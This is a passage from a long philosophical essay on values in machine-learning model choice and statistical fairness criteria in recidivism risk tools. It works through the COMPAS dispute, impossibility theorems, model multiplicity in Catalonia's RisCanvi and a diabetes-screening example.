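An engineer may have to choose between a parametric model, which has a fixed form, and a more flexible non-parametric one. She might say she prefers the first because it is simpler. If someone asks why simplicity should matter more than flexibility here, Johnson expects her to bring in social and political considerations by talking about what the program is for and where people will use it.

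Johnson finds the other version more convincing. It concerns what the virtues consist in. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored the average difference in how their bodies process the drug. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women still had enough in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson says the original researchers were following simplicity when they assumed a single kind of patient, and that patient was a man because their society treated men as the standard case. She argues that in such a society, being simple partly consists in following the social hierarchy, so we can't class simplicity as purely epistemic.

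The argument from justification proves less than it seems to, because a reason can depend on context without depending on values. If the engineer prefers the simpler model because she has only 1,000 records and a flexible model would fit chance patterns in them, she is relying on a fact about her data. Johnson needs cases in which such facts don't settle the choice of model, and she has not shown that they never settle it.

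The Ambien case is striking, but I doubt that simplicity is the culprit.

A single dose based on women's bodies would have been just as simple, and would have given men too little. Simplicity explains why there was one dose, but not why it was based on men's bodies. The researchers also had to assume that men's bodies were typical, and ordinary medical evidence later refuted that assumption. A defender of the value-free ideal can say that the trials were bad science by epistemic standards alone. Johnson could answer that the mistake lasted so long because few people thought women's metabolism worth studying. That may be true, but the ideal already allows values to influence which questions scientists ask.

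The same issue arises in risk tools, where one set of weights for both sexes is simpler than two. Johnson cites an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica in which women were 19.4 per cent more likely than comparable men to get a higher COMPAS score, although women commit less crime overall. A developer with enough records can test whether separate weights predict better. But prisons release far fewer women than men, so she may have too few records of women for the test and have to rely on an assumption. It is then fair to ask why she chose that assumption.

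### No free lunch

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan observes that many examples of values in science come from politically loaded or practical fields. Critics can therefore dismiss them as peculiar to those fields. In a longer paper, *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020), she tries to avoid this objection by arguing from a mathematical theorem.

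A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose a tool uses three yes-or-no items, so it can distinguish eight kinds of people. Suppose also that people of the same kind always have the same outcome. The developer has records for six kinds. For the other two there are four possibilities: both are rearrested, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, it will be right half the time on average, no better than a coin toss. The same is true of an algorithm that predicts the opposite of whatever the records suggest.

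David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen. Computer scientists call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

Sterkenburg sets out the three steps of Dotan's argument. First, without assumptions about the problem, predictive accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another. Second, other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification that doesn't appeal to accuracy, and it is hard to see what a purely epistemic one would be. Third, non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to provide that justification. If Dotan is right, her conclusion holds for every subject, and even for a scientist with no human limitations.

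The weak point is the condition that every pattern is equally likely. This is a very strong claim about the world, though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It treats the outcome for each unseen kind of person as a separate coin toss, unrelated to anything in the records. With 20 unseen kinds, any given set of predictions would have about a 2 per cent chance of being right about 15 or more. Anyone who accepts the condition has already assumed that learning is impossible, so Sterkenburg reasonably calls it question-begging.

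Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems cover more than this case. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, as many ways of assigning probabilities to patterns favour the first as favour the second. But this count matters to a developer only if she has no reason to find some assignments more plausible than others, and she usually has one. For example, hardly anybody thinks a man with 30 arrests is less likely to be arrested in the future than a man with none.

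According to another version of the theorem, which doesn't need the equal probabilities, for every learning algorithm there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. Sterkenburg accepts that this is enough for Dotan's first step, but thinks it only makes the old lesson of underdetermination more precise. Dotan maintains that her challenge is distinct from underdetermination, but it is hard to see how it would differ without the equal probabilities.

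### Beliefs about the problem

In the December 2025 draft of his paper, Sterkenburg argues that the need for assumptions does not by itself show a need for non-epistemic values, because the assumptions can be factual beliefs about the problem. For example, a chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of every other sample. Her belief may be false, but she holds it because of what she knows about crystals. Similarly, a criminologist who knows that offending tends to decline with age has a factual rather than political reason to include age in a risk model.

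A critic can ask what justifies the belief about crystals, then what justifies that justification, and so on. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and Johnson suggests that the decision to stop somewhere must be pragmatic, and so non-epistemic. Sterkenburg has a good answer. If no epistemic reason can provide an ultimate foundation for induction, moral values can't provide one either, since that would solve Hume's problem. So the lack of a final epistemic reason doesn't show that a moral one must take its place. He adds that Johnson's suggestion depends on engineers actively deciding where justification stops, which they may never do.

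His other argument comes from learning theory. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that the theorems treat an algorithm as taking only data as input. Many standard algorithms also need a model class, the set of rules they choose from, and the user can supply a different set for each problem. We can then ask separately whether the set suits the problem and whether the method of choosing from it is sound.

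The simplest method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on the records. Suppose the list has N rules and the developer has n records, drawn at random from the population that the tool will assess. Then, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the true error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule on the list by no more than

2 × √(ln(40N) ÷ 2n).

With 10,000 records and 100 rules, the limit is about 4 percentage points. With a trillion rules it is about 8 points, and it keeps growing as the list gets longer. A long list is likely to include some bad rules that fit the records by luck. (For infinite lists, theorists replace N with a measure of how many different patterns the rules can fit.)

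A proof connects simplicity to accuracy, which gives a developer an epistemic reason to prefer a simple model class, even if she doesn't find simplicity attractive or believe that the world is simple. But the proof compares the chosen rule only with others in the same class. If every rule in a simple class is bad, the chosen rule will be bad too, so she still needs factual beliefs to decide which rules to include.

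### What the theory leaves open

Sterkenburg tests his account on a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. For epistemic reasons, they used facts about shapes to limit what the network could learn. One such fact is that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in other parts too.

The team chose a measure of error that suited the training method. They also had to pick starting values for the weights and a mathematical function for the network's units. The evidence didn't determine any of these choices. Sterkenburg concedes that putting the theory into practice always involves non-epistemic judgements, many of them about convenience and computing power. He also admits that the design of an algorithm is hard to separate from earlier decisions about the problem, where social and ethical considerations are more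 obvious.

Even the recognised epistemic virtues need interpretation. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of parsimony in the use of computing resources. An engineer can measure it by elapsed time, number of arithmetic operations or number of passes through the data. The engineer may also have to choose between representative data and good-quality data, because clinics in underserved areas may keep records with many gaps.

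These concessions are enough to refute the strict value-free ideal. But, as with loss functions, a choice an engineer makes for convenience needn't be a moral or political one.

### Equally accurate models, different people

Unforced choices matter mainly when they lead to different predictions. *Forks Over Knives* describes *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which one tool rated a defendant as a high risk for another sexual offence and a second tool rated him as average. But the tools had different numbers of categories, so the case doesn't show how much the choice of model alone matters.

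In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) looked for models that were almost equally accurate on the same data. They found that such models may make "wildly conflicting predictions" on real recidivism data sets, and urged developers to report how much the predictions conflict.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, June 2026), a study of the RisCanvi tool, found much less of it. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, predicts whether someone will return to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime. Whether someone has done so is hard to establish, because people sometimes return for crimes they committed before their earlier sentence. The researchers turned the legal rules into a program and checked its results with specialists at the Catalan Department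 of Justice. This gave them outcomes for 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi currently learns from.

They then searched for simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. They ran the search from ten random starting points, each time keeping models whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they had found and whose error rates differed little between demographic groups. This produced 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

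Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same label to a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time. For nearly 70 per cent of people, all 78 models gave the same label. The models agreed this often even though their weights were quite different.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee such agreement. Two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 may be wrong about the same 30, and so agree about everyone. If their errors have no one in common, they disagree about 60. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average agreement for any number of models. For 78 models that each have an error rate of 30 per cent, the limit is 57 per cent. Average agreement in Catalonia was much higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

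The extra requirements about rehabilitation and group error rates may also have ruled out some models that would have disagreed. The 91 per cent figure covers only the models the search found, so another equally accurate model might label a particular prisoner differently.

### A moral choice or an arbitrary one?

Suppose the burglar is among the 30 per cent of people whose label depends on the model. Choosing the model that makes the fewest errors would look like an epistemic decision, but it might amount to choosing at random. Two typical models from the Catalan study give different labels to only about 170 of the 1,881 people in the test. If the models are equally good, luck alone will typically put one ahead by about ten people.

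The agency could also stop using labels. The models' labels differed mostly for people close to the threshold. One model might give a man 0.39 and another 0.41, and a board that saw both numbers would treat them much the same. Dropping the labels wouldn't help if the models gave him 0.2 and 0.6.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models gives him, citing the legal principle that doubts should favour the defendant. The table compares this policy with the existing tool and with the average of ten scoring systems from an earlier stage of their search.

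| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RisCanvi** | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| **Single scoring system** | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| **Lowest of 78 scores** | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single scoring system, the policy wrongly flags about 200 fewer people in the test and misses nearly 80 more who return to prison. It therefore does less harm unless a missed return is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that part of the policy's success comes from the training data. For releases after 2014, they could include only people who had already returned to prison, since the others might still do so before the five years were up. Models trained on too large a share of returns tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects for that.

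The case for the policy also depends on what the score is used for. Singh and Castillo defend it for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the prisoner. The charity that offers job training would have reason to use the highest score instead. The same 78 models and evidence would support both policies.

A developer can choose among tied models without any moral motive, just as she can leave a threshold at the software's default, and for most people in the Catalan test her choice would have made no difference. But if an equally accurate model rates the burglar as low risk, the agency can't defend using the harsher model by citing the evidence, which favours neither. It can either admit that it has no reason for using that model or give a reason about how to treat people when the evidence is in doubt.

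## Why do the statistical definitions of fairness conflict?

Two equally accurate tools can label the same prisoner differently, and a single tool can make different mistakes about different groups. The second problem became famous through a dispute that began in May 2016, when ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased. Both sides used the same records and calculated their main figures correctly.

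### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom it had assessed before trial. They then searched the county's criminal records for new arrests within two years, matching people by name and date of birth. (In a check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.)

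ProPublica counted both medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10) COMPAS scores as higher risk, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. ProPublica calculated COMPAS's error rates from data on 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher risk, new arrest** | 1,369 | 505 |
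| **Higher risk, no new arrest** | 805 | 349 |
| **Low risk, new arrest** | 532 | 461 |
| **Low risk, no new arrest** | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low-risk.

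Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had left too many people with new arrests in ProPublica's two-year data. This inflates the base rates and predictive values. It should not much affect the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique that pointed to the bottom row of the table, where a higher-risk label means much the same for both groups, since about 60 per cent of the people who get one go on to have a new arrest. It said unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. It also objected that ProPublica shouldn't have counted medium scores as higher risk. But counting only "high" scores weakened Northpointe's case. ProPublica's *Technical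 Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as white ones to get the label.

In its main rejoinder, ProPublica accepted that Black defendants could be expected to get higher-risk labels more often, but said that the results look different from the defendant's side. COMPAS had labelled 59 per cent of Black defendants higher-risk, while 51 per cent were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a tool might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

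The rejoinder also misdescribes the false positive rates. It says that 45 per cent of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified", against 23 per cent of white ones, but these are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who were labelled higher-risk. Among those labelled higher-risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants had no new arrest, so by that measure COMPAS did slightly worse for white defendants.

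### The definitions in symbols

The two sides used different definitions of fairness. Let Y be 1 if a person has the target outcome and 0 otherwise. Let Ŷ be 1 if the tool flags the person as high risk and 0 otherwise, and let G be the person's group, A or B. The bar in P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) means "given", so the expression is the probability that the tool flags a member of group A.

- Predictive parity: a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups, so their positive predictive values are equal. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).
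- Equalized odds: the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), both for y = 0 and for y = 1.
- Demographic parity: the tool flags the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Northpointe relied on predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfies, while ProPublica relied on equalized odds, which COMPAS clearly fails. COMPAS also fails demographic parity, but few people in the dispute cared. Chouldechova (2017) says in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that demographic parity suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

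These ideas often go by other names. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls demographic parity "independence" and equalized odds "separation". Its third criterion, "sufficiency", is stricter than predictive parity because it also requires the low-risk label to mean the same in both groups.

Some of ProPublica's critics defended COMPAS by appealing to calibration instead. In Chouldechova's sense, a tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests whichever group they belong to. COMPAS comes close. (Its ranks can't match the arrest rates themselves, as calibration within groups would require.)

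Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a tool has perfectly calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.4. If half of the flagged people in group A score 0.5 and half score 0.9, 70 per cent of group A's flags are right. If everyone flagged in group B scores 0.5, only 50 per cent of group B's flags are right.

### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that no tool could have satisfied both sides, because four of the quantities in ProPublica's table depend on one another. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p.

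1. The outcome occurs for Np people. The tool flags all of them except the false negatives, so there are Np × (1 − FNR) true positives.
2. The outcome does not occur for N(1 − p) people, so there are N(1 − p) × FPR false positives.
3. A share PPV of the flagged people are true positives and the rest are false positives. The number of false positives is therefore the number of true positives times (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

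Putting these together gives N(1 − p) × FPR = Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) leaves

**FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).**

The first bracket is the odds of the outcome. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ in proportion to those odds. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

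| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **People with a new arrest** | 500 | 300 |
| **True positives** | 300 | 180 |
| **False positives** | 200 | 120 |
| **People with no new arrest** | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, the tool flags the same share of the people who are later arrested, and flagged people are equally likely to be arrested. But among people who are not later arrested, members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as members of group B.

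A developer could close this gap in false positive rates only by creating a different one. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent and keep 60 per cent of its flags right, the tool would have to miss 74 per cent of group A's future arrests instead of 40 per cent. For COMPAS, Chouldechova puts the corresponding figure for Black defendants at around 70 per cent. If the tool instead applied group A's error rates to group B, it would flag 460 members of group B and be right about only 39 per cent of them. Chouldechova thinks that unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best of these choices, and notes that an agency can produce them by setting a different threshold for each group.

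Northpointe was therefore right that some gap was unavoidable, but wrong that the gap had to be this large. The odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates had been equal for the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS had a much lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

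The same formula shows that ProPublica's technical response misinterpreted the likelihood ratios for COMPAS, which are 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and the two groups start from different odds. ProPublica overlooked this when it inferred from the ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Multiplying each group's starting odds by its ratio gives odds of 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70 for Black defendants, a probability of 63 per cent, and 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45 for white defendants, a probability of 59 per cent.

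Chouldechova also calculated that if a high-risk label added a year to a sentence, COMPAS's false positive rates would mean that Black defendants with no new arrest served about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest. Black defendants' longer criminal records explain only part of the gap in labels. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

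### The theorem for probability scores

Reporting probabilities instead of labels doesn't remove the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider calibration within groups and two conditions that resemble equal error rates. Balance for the positive class requires people for whom the outcome occurs to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same of people for whom it doesn't occur.

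Their theorem states that a tool can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof needs little more than school algebra. Let y be the average score of people for whom the outcome occurs and x the average score of everyone else. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people for whom the outcome occurs. For example, if 100 people score 0.2, the outcome occurs for 20 of them, and their scores add up to 20. Dividing by the size of the group gives

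(1 − p)x + py = p, and so x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

With a base rate of 50 per cent, x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 30 per cent, x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One of these describes a useless tool that gives everybody the base rate as a score. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions without perfect prediction, but a tool can still fail to meet them.

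The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates probabilities by intuition. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages here must be 0.50 and 0.30.

### How much unfairness has to go somewhere

The theorem rules out a perfect result but gives no measure of how far a tool must fall short. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply one for tools whose scores are calibrated for the population as a whole:

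**imbalance + miscalibration = Brier score × D.**

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is summed across outcomes and miscalibration across scores, with more weight on outcomes and scores that are common and that both groups share. D is group A's share of the people for whom the outcome occurs, minus its share of the people for whom it doesn't.

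In the example with 1,000 people in each group, group A has 500 of the 800 people with a new arrest and 500 of the 1,200 without one, so D is 0.625 − 0.417, or about 0.21. The table applies the identity to three possible tools.

| Scores | Brier score | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50 for group A, 0.30 for group B** | 0.23 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| **0.40 for everyone** | 0.24 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
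| **0.80 or 0.10, correct in both groups** | 0.12 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |

Giving everyone a score of 0.40 removes the imbalance but introduces miscalibration, and the total unfairness rises slightly. Better information about individuals nearly halves the total. The impossibility theorem is a special case, because the total can be zero only if the Brier score or D is zero.

When Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on ProPublica's data, models with more information had less total unfairness. Standard methods for making a model fairer mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and tended to increase the total when they made the model less accurate.

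They call the sum "total unfairness", but it is a net figure. If a tool overrates the risk posed by group A's harmless members and underrates the risk posed by its dangerous ones, the two errors partly cancel in the sum, though neither helps the people it affects.

Elzayn and Goldin also show that the impossibility depends on having a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the outcome is the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The tool correctly predicts whether each borrower's share will be above or below a half, but nothing more, so it gives a score of 0.75 to those above and 0.25 to those below. Group A makes up nine-tenths of the upper half and one-tenth of the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to repayment. The tool is then both calibrated and balanced, although it is imperfect and the groups repay different amounts on average.

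### One model, several verdicts

The conflict also arises in models other than COMPAS. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, and checked each against more than a dozen definitions of fairness. The paper gives the data set's size as 250,000, but its tables cover about 25,750 people. These are some of the results for the most accurate model, which was right 73.7 per cent of the time.

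| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Share classed as low risk** | 4.7 points higher for white people | Biased against Black people |
| **False positive rate** | 5.4 points higher for Black people | Biased against Black people |
| **False negative rate** | 2.2 points higher for white people | Biased against Black people |
| **Share of low-risk labels that were right** | 1.2 points higher for white people | Biased against white people |
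| **Calibration** | No significant difference | No bias |
| **Same record with the race changed** | Black version more often got the better label | Possibly biased against white people |

The reasoning behind the fourth verdict, which may look odd, is that if white people with a low-risk label reoffend less often than Black people with one, white people had to meet a stricter standard to get the label.

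Joshi's tests seem to overstate how certain the differences are. By an ordinary comparison of two percentages, the 4.7-point gap is about 8 times its standard error, a measure of chance variation, whereas Joshi's test statistic is 84. The gap is real on either calculation, but the 1.2-point gap is little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Read cautiously, the results show that this model has unequal error rates and labels of about equal reliability, as COMPAS does. The evidence of bias against white people is stronger for the logistic regression model, where the gap in low-risk labels was 5 points.

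### How close a tool can come

Few agencies would insist that two groups' rates match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points may be acceptable, depending on the use. In experiments on five real data sets, they found many models that nearly equalised the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value, even when base rates differed moderately. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a model's predictions after training to come as close as possible to satisfying predictive parity, equalized odds and demographic parity together.

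Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a tool can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The later results are compatible with this proof because "nearly" can include large differences. The table shows what a tolerance of 5 points allows. Each row fixes group A's error rates and gives group B the lowest error rates within the tolerance, which bring group B's predictive value as close as possible to group A's.

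| Base rates, A and B | False positive rates | False negative rates | Positive predictive values | All within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% and 40%** | 40% and 35% | 35% and 30% | 62% and 57% | Yes |
| **50% and 30%** | 40% and 35% | 35% and 30% | 62% and 46% | No |
| **50% and 30%** | 10% and 5% | 10% and 5% | 90% and 89% | Yes |

A tool about as accurate as COMPAS could therefore handle a 10-point difference in base rates, but a 20-point difference would require a much more accurate one. In each row, the tool also has to make fewer errors of both kinds in group B than in group A. This is mathematically possible, but the records may not contain the information needed to do it, and making the tool worse for group A is a poor alternative.

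Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality is easier when an agency can select only a few people, as with a limited number of loans. But selecting fewer people can shrink the difference between two groups' false positive rates without changing their ratio. Suppose the tool flags so few people that it misses 90 per cent of future arrests, and 60 per cent of its flags are still right. With base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the false positive rates are 6.7 and 2.9 per cent, within 5 points of each other. A harmless member of group A is still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B, the same ratio as when the rates were 40 and 17 per cent.

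### What the theorem does and doesn't prove

The theorem takes the base rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) ask what happens if people change their behaviour in response to the consequences of a label. An agency could then equalise the error rates across groups and set each group's penalties so that both groups offend at the same rate. Equalized odds and predictive parity would both hold, but members of one group might pay a larger fine than members of the other for the same label.

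A longer list of criteria would not settle the matter either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy every criterion on any finite list and still treat two groups differently in a way the list doesn't cover.

The theorem also doesn't show whether COMPAS was fair. It applies to whatever outcome the records contain, even if arrests are a poor guide to offending, and it gives no reason to prefer one criterion to another. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to the common description of these results as an "impossibility of fairness", because the results prove that balancing particular statistics is impossible, not that fairness is. They call this "mistaking the map for the territory" and worry that people will conclude that every choice is equally legitimate, when the results show only that there are no easy answers.

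They add that comparisons between groups leave out what each person is owed regardless of how others fare. COMPAS gave the wrong label to 36 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants. Closing that gap by making more mistakes about white defendants would help no one. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues for a move from "formal" to "substantive" fairness, because a tool can meet mathematical standards and still make oppression worse.

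Green and Hu are right about the name, but the theorem still matters for what we can believe about justice. Someone who believes that justice requires calibration within groups and both kinds of balance must conclude that no imperfect tool can be just to groups with different base rates, unless they give up at least one of the three requirements.

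## Does any statistical definition capture moral fairness?

Anyone who gives up one of these requirements needs a reason for keeping the others, and people on both sides appeal to the principle that fairness means treating like cases alike. Suppose the parole board released the burglar who scored 0.45, and the police did not arrest him in the next two years. He was then like everyone else who was not rearrested. If that likeness matters, a fair tool should flag the same share of such people in every racial group, as equalized odds requires. But he was also like everyone else with a 0.45 chance of rearrest, including the people whom the police did arrest. The idea behind calibration within groups is that a fair tool should give all of these people the same score, if this second likeness matters.

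The principle therefore supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome. The entry blurs this by describing them as equally likely to reoffend, although two people with the same chance of rearrest can have different outcomes. A board doesn't know those outcomes on the day of the hearing, but that doesn't rule out using them to judge whether its decisions are fair. We often judge criminal trials by how they treat the innocent, although no court knows in advance who is innocent. ProPublica did little to explain why fairness required comparing people with the same outcome. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, complain that it gave no clear argument for regarding unequal error rates as discriminatory.

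### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a procedure that is obviously fair and then checks which criteria it violates. In the example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

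| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| **People whose coin lands heads** | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| **Share predicted heads** | 60% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 75% | 60% |
| **Average score of those who get heads** | 0.69 | 0.52 |

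No one could make better predictions than the algorithm, and it ignores which room a case is in. Yet it simultaneously violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collects, even though the two rooms have equal base rates. It makes more mistakes in room B because room A happens to contain clear cases and room B borderline ones. If the algorithm is fair, none of the ten criteria can be a necessary condition of fairness, which leaves calibration within groups as the only remaining candidate.

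This is a good argument against the ten criteria, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. It is a much weaker argument for calibration. The scores in the example are the true chances, which are calibrated in any group, so calibration could not have failed the test. Hedden argues only briefly for calibration itself. Without it, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities in the two groups, which seems to him to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and that violating the other criteria may still be evidence of unfairness.

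In a variation on the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for room A and 0.3 for room B, so the algorithm has to use people's rooms to be calibrated. Hedden says if calibration and blindness to group membership can't both be necessary for fairness, he would be inclined to reject blindness as a requirement.

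### Screening for diabetes

Diabetes screening presents a realistic version of the same choice. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on 18,000 American adults to estimate the risk of diabetes. One model used age and body mass index (weight relative to height), and the other also used race and ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5 per cent.

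For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race gives a diabetes risk of about 1.15 per cent, so a clinic would not screen the patient. Among Asian patients with that score, close to 2 per cent have diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, the same model gives 1.9 per cent, but the true figure is 1.3 per cent. If clinics used this model, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 per cent of white patients would be screened even though they could expect to be worse off for it. The model that includes race avoids these systematic errors.

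Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also tried to equalise the false negative rates. With a threshold of 1.5 per cent for everyone, the model that includes race misses 1.7 per cent of white patients who have diabetes and under 0.1 per cent of Asian patients who have it. Thresholds of 0.9 per cent for white patients and 2.5 per cent for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7 per cent. But a clinic would then screen a white patient with a 1 per cent risk and turn away an Asian patient with a 2 per cent risk, which would benefit neither patient.

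The diabetes example is about as favourable to calibration as one could find, because a needless blood test and an undiagnosed illness both harm the patient. An accurate estimate therefore serves the patient's interests. When a court detains a harmless man, it harms him for the sake of other people. He may have no interest in an accurate score, and the argument that everyone does better with calibrated estimates does not apply to his case. Diabetes is also easier to measure than crime, since a laboratory can test everyone in a survey.

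### What does one person's score mean?

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it cannot, because everyone belongs to many groups.

Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group. Suppose a tool gives ten people a score of 0.8 and the police arrest eight. The other two also form a group, and their arrest rate is zero. Any score that is sometimes wrong has such a group. The argument also works with ordinary groups, which matters because a defender could fairly object that no tool should have to be calibrated for people nobody can identify in advance. In Hu's main example, everyone has a score of 8, and the eight kinds of people are equally common.

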